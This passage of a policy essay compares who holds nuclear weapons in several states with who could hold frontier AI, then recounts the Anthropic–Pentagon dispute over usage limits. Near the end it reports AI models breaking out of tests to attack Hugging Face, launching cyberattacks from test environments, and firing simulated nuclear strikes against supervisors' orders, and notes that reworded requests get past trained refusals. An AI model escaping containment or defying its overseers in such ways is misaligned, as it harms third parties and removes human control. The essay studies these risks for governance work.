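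- that he can always commit the nuclear forces, and that nobody can activate a weapon without his order;
- that the forces' readiness and deployment follow his directives;
- that the weapons and nuclear materials are safe from hostile acts, and the secrets from leaks.

The first of these contains both halves of the always/never dilemma. The second is unusual because someone other than the commanders checks whether they are following the president's orders. The methods are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a gendarme has a key or a code, or only watches.

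The gendarmerie's specialized unit had just 50 people in 2014, or about 300 with reinforcements. It had one post for the air force's weapons, another at the Île Longue submarine base, and a third for guarding transports. The gendarmerie moved under the interior ministry in 2009, but the unit's commander answers directly to the defense minister, outside the chain of command of the bombers and submarines. By contrast, the American base commanders who became the AEC's custodians in 1956 were responsible for checking themselves.

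In 2007, an American B-52 carried six nuclear warheads that everyone took for dummies, and nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours. General Patrick Charaix, who commanded France's strategic air forces, told the Assemblée nationale that the first thing the new American bomber and missile command did was visit France and ask about government control and the gendarmes. Charaix was praising his own organization, and outsiders cannot easily check the report's claim that the French unit has had no incidents. But the B-52 incident involved carelessness rather than disloyalty, and an inspector from another organization might well have caught the mistake.

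### China: the party's commission and the store in the mountains

China has gone furthest in keeping warheads away from missiles. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) think it stores nearly all of its roughly 620 warheads separately from their launchers (*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*). Many are in a central facility in the Qinling mountains, and most of the rest are in regional stores. Little is publicly known about who held the first warheads in the 1960s, but the rules on command date from 1967, when the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, issued regulations for the nuclear forces. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, Chinese leaders have since put strict control ahead of the missile force's survival whenever they had to choose between the two.

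The commission belongs to both the Communist Party and the state, and its chairman, Xi Jinping, also leads the party. China's official statements say only that the nuclear forces follow the commission's orders. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says that the chairman alone has the authority to launch. That is plausible given Xi's power, but the article is a commentary and does not cite the rule itself.

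Kristensen and colleagues suggest that Xi's purges make it unlikely that he would hand warheads "over to the military" in normal times. This wording is confusing, because by their own account the base that oversees the central store belongs to the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles. Special units at each regional missile base also store and transport the warheads assigned to it. The separation therefore seems to be within one service, between the units that store warheads and the brigades that would have only missiles in peacetime, with the party's commission above both.

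Analysts describe six stages of alert between peacetime and launch. At the fourth stage, designated base commanders receive authority to launch, but only after the commission issues a formal order, which is the sixth stage. The officers can therefore prepare a launch without permission to carry it out.

Higher readiness would make it difficult for China to store warheads separately from its missiles. The Pentagon believes China wants to be able to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before incoming ones destroy them. China would have only minutes to do this, too little time to bring warheads out of a mountain. China has built 320 new silos for solid-fuel missiles, and the Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of them. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in satellite images, and nobody outside China knows whether the missiles have warheads.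 Some American officials also told the researchers that submarines on patrol carry nuclear warheads, but nobody has confirmed this.

China could still keep its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime and attach them in a crisis. Kristensen and colleagues think an attack would probably follow a period of rising tension, which would leave time to attach them. Even after a surprise attack, some of the mobile missiles hidden in tunnels would survive. The leadership also has reasons not to trust the Rocket Force. In July 2023 it removed the force's commander and its political commissar, the party's representative, and replaced them with generals from the air force and the navy. American intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly.

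If China does keep warheads on its silo missiles, the storage units can no longer withhold them, and the brigades will have complete weapons. The leadership would then need codes or additional people at the launch sites to replace the control it now gets from storing warheads away from the missiles. Launch practice makes this need more pressing. In a 2021 exercise, instructors told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would kill it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. Reports did not specify whether the unit was nuclear. Training commanders to react this way is useful in a war, but it also produces the kind of officer Truman worried about.

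### Checks that do not need a civilian custodian

| | First holder | Holder now | Between the holder and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | Security police, reportedly | 12th Main Directorate and the armed services | Release codes; separate storage for many weapons; the defense minister's part in a first strike (all reported) |
| Britain | Royal Air Force | Royal Navy | The prime minister's order and the crew's procedures; no coded lock |
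| France | Air force | Air force and navy | The president's order; a separate control system that includes gendarmes |
| China | Unclear | Rocket Force storage units, for most warheads | Separate storage; orders from the Central Military Commission |

In the American dispute of 1948, hardly anyone proposed giving the bombs to the military and having a different organization watch the military. Donald Carpenter came closest with his plan for two chains of command, but both would have run from the secretary of defense through his department.

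A second armed body can resist by force, which the AEC's eleven employees at Site Baker could not do. It can also be stationed on an alert base without slowing operations much, as the gendarmes are. But it may seek power for itself. If the KGB had still held warheads in August 1991, one of the coup's leaders would have controlled them. A small unit with a narrow job, like the French one, is much less dangerous than a secret police force with its own army. The United States had no national gendarmerie in 1948. A new armed force with atomic bombs would hardly have reassured senators who feared military rule, but the government could have created a small one.

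A party organ like China's Central Military Commission was never an option for the United States. Such an organ protects the party's rule, which is not the same as protecting the public, and the purges show that it does not guarantee reliable officers either.

Separate inspection would have been the easiest of these checks for Washington to adopt. Inspectors don't have to release weapons, so they cause little delay, and Forrestal's argument about speed would not have applied to them. Inspectors could not have stopped a garrison that had decided to seize its weapons, but they could have reported that locks were set to a known code or that a bomber was carrying the wrong load. The AEC kept a right of access to weapons in military custody, but the 1952 rules did not require it to check whether the officers holding them were following the president's instructions.

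## What explains who gets custody

The Soviet leadership reportedly gave its first bombs to the security police, Britain gave its bombs to the air force, and in India scientists apparently kept the bombs' cores. Political scientists have tried to explain such differences by how quickly a state might need its weapons, how much its leaders trust their officers, and how strong its neighbors' armies are. Historians of the American case add weapon design and the interests of the agencies involved. Each explanation fits some countries well and others badly. Most of the theories also mainly explain when commanders gain the ability to fire, rather than who possesses the weapons.

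### Urgency and trust

Feaver's *Guarding the guardians* models how nuclear command changes over time and applies the model to American custody. The first of the model's two variables is time-urgency, meaning how soon a state believes it must be able to fire. Urgency is high when the arsenal is small or exposed and a nuclear-armed enemy is close, because a state that waits may lose its weapons. The second is the condition of civil-military relations, above all whether political leaders trust their officers to obey.

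Urgency pushes leaders toward delegative control, and distrust pushes them toward assertive control. The model therefore predicts that a state will delegate if it may have to fire quickly and trusts its officers, and will keep control at the center if it can wait and distrusts them. The prediction is less clear for a state that must hurry but distrusts its officers, or one that trusts them and has time.

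The model fits the first decade of American nuclear custody well. In 1948 the Soviet Union had no bomb, American crews needed a day or more to assemble one, and Truman worried that a rash lieutenant colonel might use one, so both variables favored civilian custody. By 1957 a surprise attack was possible, and Eisenhower, a former general, trusted his commanders. He gave the military most of the weapons and some of the authority to use them.

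Kennedy's locks fit this explanation less well, because he tightened control while missiles were increasing the need to be able to launch quickly. Distrust and the new lock technology were both part of the reason. Feaver and Geers describe coded locks as separating "possession from usability", and a president who can do that has less need to choose between speed and safety. Feaver would probably accept adding technology to the explanation, since he told the Senate that the right balance depends on technological advances as well as the strategic setting.

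Pakistan is a harder case for Feaver's theory. It borders a nuclear-armed enemy, which should lead civilian leaders to delegate control of the weapons to the military, but it has also had four military takeovers, which should make them keep tight control themselves. Narang considers the theory the best available, but he asks of such conflicts, in a passage Arceneaux quotes, "which variable is determinate and under what circumstances?" Arceneaux also objects that the theory assumes civilians are in charge and decide how much to entrust to the military. In Pakistan the army has mostly made that decision itself, so a prime minister's distrust of the army could have little effect.

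Feaver extended his ideas to new nuclear states in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992/93). He had little evidence beyond the American case, so he offered a deductive framework for others to check as facts emerged.

### Arceneaux's three questions

Arceneaux (2021) made the most systematic attempt to check it almost thirty years later, in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, which studies the nuclear states other than the two superpowers. Like Narang, he classifies states by when leaders give commanders the ability to fire, and he adds a third type between Feaver's two. To classify a state, he looks at who controls the weapons administratively, where their parts are kept, and what locks they have.

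| Type | When commanders can fire | Weapons in peacetime | Locks | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative | Already in peacetime | Assembled and attached to their missiles or aircraft | None, or commanders have the codes | Accidental or unauthorized use |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | In parts, but close together | Local custodians can bypass them | Unintended escalation |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis | In parts, and far apart | Strong, with codes at the center | An enemy cuts off the leaders before they can give an order |

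Conditional control is dangerous because of the shift to military control. An enemy who sees crews attaching warheads to missiles may conclude that an attack is coming and strike first, even if the crews are only preparing to defend themselves. The shift also gives officers more influence over nuclear decisions just when leaders know least about what is happening.

To predict a state's type, Arceneaux asks three questions in a fixed order, which is his answer to Narang's complaint:

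1. Does the state face a nearby enemy with decisively stronger conventional forces and terrain it can cross? If so, assertive control is ruled out.
2. Do coups, rebellion or mass protest threaten the regime? For a state with such an enemy, a yes means conditional control and a no means delegative control. For a state without one, a yes means assertive control, and a no leads to the last question.
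3. How much autonomy do the armed forces have? High autonomy means delegative control, and low autonomy means assertive control.

The first question matters because a weaker state wants its enemy to fear that even a limited invasion would bring a nuclear response. The threat is more believable if units near the front can carry it out, and France gave its First Army short-range nuclear weapons for this purpose during the Cold War. The second matters because a government that fears a coup wants to keep the weapons away from its rivals. For the third, Arceneaux measures autonomy by who controls ordinary military matters, such as senior appointments, deployments and doctrine. He leaves out control of nuclear weapons, since including it would have made the argument circular.

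Arceneaux reports that this scheme correctly predicts nine of ten cases, or eight of nine if he leaves out North Korea, where information is poor. He lists only eight regional powers, so he presumably counts some more than once, in different periods. His article examines one country of each type in detail: India (assertive), Pakistan (conditional) and Britain (delegative).

Arceneaux's model works best for Pakistan, a case that Feaver's model had trouble explaining. Between 1998 and Arceneaux's study, India spent an average of about $44 billion a year on its armed forces and Pakistan about $8 billion. Feroz Hassan Khan, the retired Pakistani brigadier, told him that India could break through decisively within one to two weeks. Under his model, a strong neighbor and an unstable regime should together produce conditional control, and the evidence mostly supports this. General Kidwai, the former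 head of the Strategic Plans Division, has claimed that the weapons have twelve-digit codes. But Arceneaux cites several analysts who think custodians could bypass the locks, and Khan has written that custodians must be "technically self-sufficient" in case no order arrives.

The correct prediction for Pakistan depends on a disputed judgment that India is decisively superior. Some analysts think the gap between the two armies is smaller than the budgets suggest. If India is not decisively superior, Arceneaux's questions lead to assertive control for Pakistan, which would be wrong. The prediction for India depends just as much on his judgment of the threat from China. China defeated India in 1962, but Arceneaux decides that the mountains between them protect India from a serious invasion. If they don't, the theory predicts delegative control for India, the opposite of what it has. His judgments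 are reasonable, but he made them knowing which ones would make the theory's predictions correct.

In India, too, the prediction is correct but the cause is uncertain, because either of two causes would lead to assertive control. Arceneaux considers India's government safe from its own army, so he attributes assertive control to the army's low autonomy. But Arun Prakash, a retired Indian admiral, told him that politicians kept nuclear weapons from the military partly because they feared the weapons would give it power at home. That sounds more like the fear of a domestic rival in the second question.

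The theory has more trouble explaining China in 1969. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on a shared land border, the Soviet army was much better armed, and the Cultural Revolution had thrown China into turmoil. The theory seems to predict conditional control under these conditions, but outside specialists generally think China kept its few weapons under assertive control throughout. Arceneaux could reply that China was too big to conquer quickly, but then the first question would have to cover a country's size as well as its enemy's strength.

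### What designs allow and what agencies want

Weapon design explains some changes in custody that these political theories do not. As India moves to missiles in canisters and on submarines, its scientists may lose custody of the cores even if its politicians trust the armed forces no more than before.

However, Britain's first bombs also came in two parts, and the Royal Air Force held both. A weapon's design affects how much time and effort separate custody takes, but political leaders still decide whether it is worthwhile.

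Bureaucratic interest is the other common explanation. Arceneaux draws on a long line of research holding that military organizations want resources, control of their internal affairs, and freedom to make operational decisions. He quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who wrote that military leaders "prefer poverty with autonomy to wealth with dependency". Officers who hold nuclear weapons have more autonomy because they can write their own procedures and depend less on distant leaders in a crisis. This explanation implies that officers will seek custody whatever the strategic situation.

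The US armed services first asked for custody of the bombs in 1946, when there was no nuclear rival and hardly any bombs to transfer, and they kept asking. Their reasons changed from training to speed to the safety of scattered weapons, but the request stayed much the same. They probably wanted custody for its own sake, although some of their reasons were also good.

The theory that agencies guard their territory does not easily explain why the AEC offered capsules to the military in 1951 or proposed giving up its last weapons in 1966. The AEC may have served its interests by giving up custody that had become a burden, but if keeping weapons and giving them away both count as self-interest, the theory cannot predict which an agency will do. It is better at explaining what organizations ask for than what presidents grant them.

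### Possession and timing are separate outcomes

The table compares these explanations with the custody arrangements they are meant to explain. The entries on threat and civil-military relations are rough judgments, and much of the rest relies on unconfirmed reports, especially for North Korea.

| State | Threat | Civil-military relations | Weapon design | Custodian | Use authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
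| United States, 1948 | No nuclear rival | President doubted the services' restraint | Removable capsule | AEC | President |
| United States, 1959 | Surprise Soviet attack | President trusted his commanders | Increasingly sealed | Mostly the armed forces | President; some commanders in advance |
| Soviet Union, 1950s | American bombers | Party feared its own army | Warheads apart from launchers | Security police at first, reportedly | Party leaders |
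| Britain, since 1969 | Soviet Union, then Russia, across the sea | Stable; leaders trust officers | Complete weapons on submarines | Mainly the Royal Navy | Prime minister |
| France, Cold War | Soviet army | Attempted coup in 1961, then stable | Complete weapons on alert | Armed forces, with gendarmes watching | President |
| China, now | United States | Party distrusts some commanders | Most warheads apart from missiles | Rocket Force storage units | Central Military Commission |
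| India, older weapons | Pakistan and China | Civilians keep officers at a distance | Separate parts | Scientific agencies, reportedly | Political Council under the prime minister |
| Pakistan, now | Stronger Indian army | Army dominates | Separate parts | Strategic Plans Division | National Command Authority under the prime minister |
| Israel, 1973 | Egypt and Syria | Influential army under civilian ministers | Unassembled bombs | Civilian atomic agency, probably | Prime minister, perhaps with the defense minister |
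| North Korea, now | United States and South Korea | Ruler fears rivals | Warheads apart from missiles, reportedly | A party military committee, reportedly | Kim Jong Un |

India and China both have assertive control in Arceneaux's sense, because their leaders wait until late to hand down the ability to fire. Yet scientists reportedly hold the cores in India, while soldiers hold the warheads in China. Britain and Pakistan both leave the weapons with the military, but a British submarine crew can fire in peacetime and a Pakistani missile crew apparently cannot. Even if Arceneaux's theory correctly predicted when every state hands down the ability to fire, it would not explain who holds the weapons until then.

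Who possesses the weapons and how tightly they are controlled can also move in opposite directions. Kennedy's locks tightened control over weapons that stayed in military hands, while the emergency rules of 1956 loosened control over weapons that the AEC still legally held. Treating military possession as delegative control would misclassify both cases.

A country does not always fit one type. Narang points out that a state may use different arrangements for different parts of its force, as the United States did when it put locks on bombs in Europe but not on the weapons aboard its submarines. India may also be using different arrangements for its older weapons and its submarines.

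Few countries have given civilians possession of nuclear weapons, so the cases can be compared directly. The United States in 1948, India with its older weapons and Israel in 1973 all had, or probably had, a civilian agency that made the bombs, weapons stored in parts, and leaders who expected to have hours or days to assemble them. Conditions in Britain were much the same in 1953, but it gave both parts of its bombs to the air force. The most obvious difference is that British leaders trusted their officers with the bombs and saw little need for an outside custodian. Distrust alone does not lead to civilian custody, since the Soviet Union turned to its police and China to separate units of its own army. Civilian custody seems to require leaders who want to keep the weapons from their officers, a capable civilian agency that already exists, and enough time to assemble the weapons. This is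 a guess from three cases, and the Indian and Israeli governments have never confirmed their arrangements.

### How much nine states can show

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa had six bombs before dismantling them around 1990. Arceneaux's three questions lead to five possible outcomes, so his ten cases average two per outcome. Misjudging one case could remove half the evidence for an outcome.

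The cases are not independent either. The Soviet custodian began as a department that studied American weapons. Both India and Pakistan named their top nuclear body a "Command Authority", an American term. Two countries that faced the same kind of threat may therefore have similar arrangements only because one copied the other.

Secrecy makes the evidence likely to overstate how firmly nuclear weapons are controlled. Much of what Arceneaux adds on India and Pakistan comes from interviews with retired officials, who can describe how the system is supposed to work but have reasons to make it sound reliable. Indian officials assured him that codes and procedures would keep missiles in canisters and on submarines under political control. They may be right, but outsiders cannot inspect the codes.

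No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a single Army organization both built the bombs dropped that year and prepared them for use. The theories can therefore be checked against rules, storage sites and exercises, but not against what commanders do in a nuclear war. Pakistan's officers might keep weapons locked longer than their plans allow, or India's leaders might release theirs much earlier than they now intend. Decades without an unauthorized launch may mean that an arrangement is sound, or only that no commander under it has been losing a battle while unable to reach headquarters.

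## What custody would mean for a militarily decisive AI

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the model weights of o3, one of the company's AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Keating (2026) described the delivery in the Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes.

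According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), by late August o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, for scientists from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos works for the branch of the Energy Department that inherited the AEC's weapons work, so the AEC's successor had taken custody of a copy of a private company's model.

Although o3 is not militarily decisive, OpenAI's delivery of it to Los Alamos shows how custody of an AI system differs from custody of a bomb. OpenAI still had the model after delivering a copy, whereas the AEC had nine fewer bombs after Truman sent nine to Guam in 1951.

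### The six duties of 1948, applied to AI

The Military Liaison Committee's list of a custodian's duties began with accounting for weapons and their components. Even for bombs this was imperfect. According to the Department of Defense history, different accounting procedures, particularly before 1961, left minor conflicts in its totals. Stolen model weights would be harder to notice than a missing bomb, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. A custodian would therefore have to track who opened the file, which machines run an authorized copy, and how much data left the building. It would also have to track half-trained versions of the model and the keys to any encrypted copies, much as the 1948 list covered the non-nuclear parts of bombs.

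Physical protection would still mean fences and guards, now around data centers. It would also mean defending the computer network and vetting the staff, since a thief could come in over the network or already work there. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study by Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even from an AI project as secure as wartime Los Alamos. The United States vets people who work with nuclear weapons through a Personnel Reliability Program. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar, thinks military AI needs something similar, though the nuclear program has had lapses (in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

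Testing would replace routine inspection and give the custodian much less evidence. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors can measure something physical. Under a treaty on medium-range missiles, for example, they used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI model is likely to cause harm. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more hopeful, arguing that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy advanced models. Both could be right, because an auditor can check that a company ran certain tests and restricted access even if no test proves the model safe.

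Repair would mean training the model further to correct faults, or replacing it. The 1948 list included only the repairs a custodian was able to make, and a custodian without AI researchers could make very few. Its model would also quickly become outdated. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-5, in the same month that Los Alamos announced it was running o3.

The duty to make weapons available for training would change most. In the 1940s a crew could practice with a bomb, hand it back and be no closer to using one. Someone who practices with an AI system is already using its full abilities. Handing it back may also be harder. Grider told Keating that he was surprised by how fast people at Los Alamos became dependent on the new tool.

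Research access would let scientists look for weaknesses and possible improvements in the model. They would learn more from examining the weights than from only sending the model questions, but every copy of the weights that leaves for study must also be protected. A laboratory that studies the model on its own secure machines reduces this problem.

| Duty | Developer | Cloud operator | Civilian agency | Armed forces |
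|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for copies | Knows which versions exist | Has the access records | Could audit the records | Could track copies on their own networks |
| Protection | Defends its network and vets staff | Secures buildings and machines | Could set standards and vet staff | Could supply guards and defend against foreign attack |
| Testing | Knows the model best, but judges its own product | Small role | Could test independently | Could test with their own users and missions |
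| Retraining and repair | Best qualified | Supplies the computers | Would have to hire researchers | Would have to hire researchers |
| Access for users | Can grant or cut off accounts | Runs the service | Could approve users | Could run a copy and train their people |
| Access for research | Has its own scientists | Small role | Has national laboratories | Could report faults |

Today, only the developers, together with the cloud companies whose machines they use, could do nearly all of this. The armed forces are roughly where they were with nuclear weapons in 1947, before their crews learned the work under AEC supervision. Learning this way would be easier with AI, because officers could learn on one copy while the developer kept another.

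A civilian agency looks best suited to testing and research, though it can share the work with outside organizations, as the Energy Department does at Los Alamos. A contractor manages the laboratory for the department, and OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that the company would work with Microsoft on its project there.

### Six differences from a bomb

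The most important difference from nuclear weapons is probably that model weights can be copied. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission could withhold the nuclear capsules because it had all of them. An agency that held model weights could withhold them only if nobody else had a copy, and the developer would have had one before the agency did. Copying therefore favors the developer. It also helps the military, which could get its own copy without taking anyone else's, and leaves a civilian custodian with little power to deny access.

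An AI system also needs computers and people to run it. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper processors, and a system that served a whole military would presumably need far more. The Federation of American Scientists puts current investment in AI data centers at over $400 billion, compared with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project. Few government agencies could build a duplicate, which also favors the developer and its cloud partners. But a government can find a large data center, guard it and cut off its power. It can't do any of this to a file of weights, so a government that wanted physical control of AI would do better to control the computers. Several scholars in Hatz's review reach a similar conclusion about international agreements, and propose controlling advanced chips roughly as existing treaties control uranium and plutonium.

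The same model can serve a bank and an air force, so restricting it to military use would take it away from its civilian users. The promise of atomic power was a reason for choosing a civilian agency in 1946, before any commercial reactors existed, and the argument is stronger for a product that people already use. This favors custody by the developer, or by a civilian agency if the government insists on a public custodian. The exception would be a separate military version. Grogan (2026) predicts in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a classified line of AI, with its own data and rules, will permanently diverge from the commercial one. If so, the armed forces could keep the classified version without depriving anyone else. However, the paper offers more argument than evidence, and the model that went to Los Alamos was a commercial one.

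Private companies built and own these systems. Truman could move the bombs from the Army to the AEC by executive order because both were parts of the government. To take a model from a company, a president would need the company's agreement or a law that allowed him to seize it. This favors the developer, at least in peacetime.

Frequent updates strengthen the developer's position further. Each new version of a model needs fresh tests, whereas a stored bomb stays the same for years, so a crew can learn one design and inspect it against a fixed standard. A developer in a dispute with the armed forces could also withhold the next version, leaving them with their old copy.

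Finally, an AI system may do things nobody ordered. Leicht's *Locked Down* cites an internal OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which AI models, playing roles in simulated conflicts, launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' commands. The attack on Hugging Face was real, though the simulations may exaggerate the danger because nothing real was at stake. A bomb's custodian only had to keep people away from it, whereas an AI system's custodian would also have to contain the system.

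Developers know most about how their models behave, but the Hugging Face attack began in a developer's own tests. It would be odd to leave containment entirely to the organization whose containment failed, so this difference favors a civilian agency, at least as an inspector with the power to shut a system down. The agency would need to be very capable. Leicht also writes that Anthropic's models have launched cyberattacks from inside the test environments of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body.

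### Could an AI system have a coded lock?

Wiesner's aims for the permissive action link ranged from stopping one unstable person to thwarting a foreign power. Access credentials, hardware-bound weights and trained refusals could each achieve some of these aims for an AI system.

Access credentials are the accounts, passwords and keys that let approved people use a model on someone else's computers. Developers already rely on them for models that are good at breaking into computers. Since April 2026 Anthropic has limited its Mythos model, and OpenAI its GPT-5.5-Cyber, to approved security partners, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). The operator can record every request, give different users different powers, and cut someone off immediately. These controls work fairly well against one unstable user. But an approved user can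 misuse the model until somebody notices, and credentials can't stop anyone who has the weights or runs the servers.

Hardware-bound weights would come closest to a real PAL. Chip makers already sell processors with a protected area that can hold secret keys and decrypt data. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could run them, and a thief who copied the file could not use it. Researchers have also proposed chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new authorization. However, security researchers have repeatedly broken into the protected areas of processors, especially with physical access to the chip, and the lock would not protect an unencrypted copy from an earlier stage of training. Tampering is also less risky for the thief than it is with a PAL, which can disable the one weapon he has stolen. If he ruins a chip, he still has the file and can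 try again on another.

Trained refusals are the weakest of these. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, which discourages casual misuse and works without any message from headquarters. But users can often get around a refusal by rewording or disguising the request, and someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The Federation of American Scientists warns that many kinds of people could misuse AI systems in this way even with safeguards. The model also cannot verify from a typed order that the president sent it. A model trained to refuse could therefore fail on both sides of the always/never dilemma, by blocking a lawful order and obeying a cleverly worded unlawful one.

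A government could combine all of these, but it would still have to decide who keeps the keys. If the developer kept them, the armed forces might lose the system during a war because of the company's policy or bankruptcy, which is why Grogan thinks a government should hold the weights itself. If the armed forces kept the keys, the lock would not restrain them, just as the Minuteman locks did not restrain their crews if Blair's story is true. A civilian agency could keep the keys with only a small staff, without storing or running the model. This may be the most practical way to revive the AEC's old role, although commanders would object to the delay, as Forrestal did.

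The lock would also give less control than a PAL does, because an unlocked AI system could do many more things than a bomb can, including some that the person with the key never intended.

Both sides of an AI race might benefit from good locks, but sharing them would be hard. In a study included in Hatz's review, Jeffrey Ding examined American attempts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risks revealing secrets. He applied this finding to a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI".

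### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Some scholars think nuclear weapons are a poor guide to AI. Hatz reviewed 43 English-language works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, which she found by searching academic databases and the web and following up references. They covered the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Custody is not among these areas, so the question of who should physically hold an AI system seems to have received little attention.

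Hatz found that authors use the analogy in three main ways:

- It gives them concepts for thinking about rivalry. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects.
- It warns them what to avoid. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, partly because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead, and an AI treaty could fail in the same way.
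- It makes ambitious ideas respectable. Governments once seriously discussed giving dangerous nuclear work to an international monopoly, so proposing the same for AI sounds less absurd.

Critics of the comparison with nuclear weapons object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, comes largely from private companies, and changes quickly. They add that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that none of the three uses of the comparison requires the technologies to be closely alike. If some difference would make a nuclear policy fail for AI, finding that out is itself a lesson.

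This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the differences alone make the comparison useless. But by that standard, a nuclear policy counts as instructive whether or not it would work for AI. It helps to ask which feature of the bomb made a policy work. Storing capsules separately worked because nobody could copy a capsule, so the practice does not transfer to model weights, though it might transfer to chips. Hatz also left out work that made no recommendations or did not engage enough with a nuclear case, so her review shows how people use the analogy but not how many scholars reject it.

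Fujimoto and Benz defend the analogy more directly. They argue that both technologies could threaten human survival, that nuclear arms control is the longest record of hostile superpowers making verifiable agreements, and that AI researchers already know the basics of deterrence. The record of agreements is the best of these reasons. Researchers' familiarity with deterrence makes the analogy easier to explain but not more accurate.

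The Federation's report came out of a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. The participants found the analogy "informative and incomplete". Their main objection was that governments built and controlled nuclear weapons, while companies build AI for commercial reasons. Some thought that talk of a new Manhattan Project hides this difference, and that Washington cannot rely on central secrecy or direct state control. They also noted that people understand the effects of a nuclear weapon far better than the risks of AI, and they doubted that governments could create anything like the nuclear nonproliferation system for AI.

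Panda adds that "fissile material is not compute" (computing power). Only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a bomb, and inspectors know roughly how much of each a state needs. Nobody can say with the same confidence how much computing power a dangerous AI system needs, because data and training methods matter too. This makes it harder to control AI through physical custody of data centers, since an agency would not know which ones to guard.

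He also doubts that a single event will show everyone that AI has arrived, as Hiroshima did for the atomic bomb. The May-Johnson bill reached Congress within two months of Hiroshima, when the whole world knew what atomic bombs could do and the Army had all of them. If an AI system became decisive gradually, through a series of updates, officials might not start debating custody until several companies had similar systems and much of the government depended on them.

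## Who holds frontier AI now and who sets the terms of its military use

By early 2026, several American companies were offering the armed forces frontier AI, the most capable models at the time. The companies kept the model weights and sold the Pentagon access, often through a contractor or cloud provider, under contracts that specified how the Pentagon could use the models. That winter, the Pentagon and one of the companies, Anthropic, had a dispute over who should set those terms.

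Intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in November 2024 through the software contractor Palantir, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. The Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's security agency granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

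Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its rules for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement. For more than a year the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem.

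### The two refusals and the February deadline

In the fall of 2025, the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Starting in December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, emailed draft wording back and forth with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

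Amodei supported the ban on autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" clause, which must have left Michael little room to grant exceptions.

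Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable". He also said many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and from other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

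Lin later pointed out that these threats conflict, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. Using the Defense Production Act would have come closer to government control of a private model, but Hegseth did not use it, so no court has decided whether it allows a president to override a developer's terms.

On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

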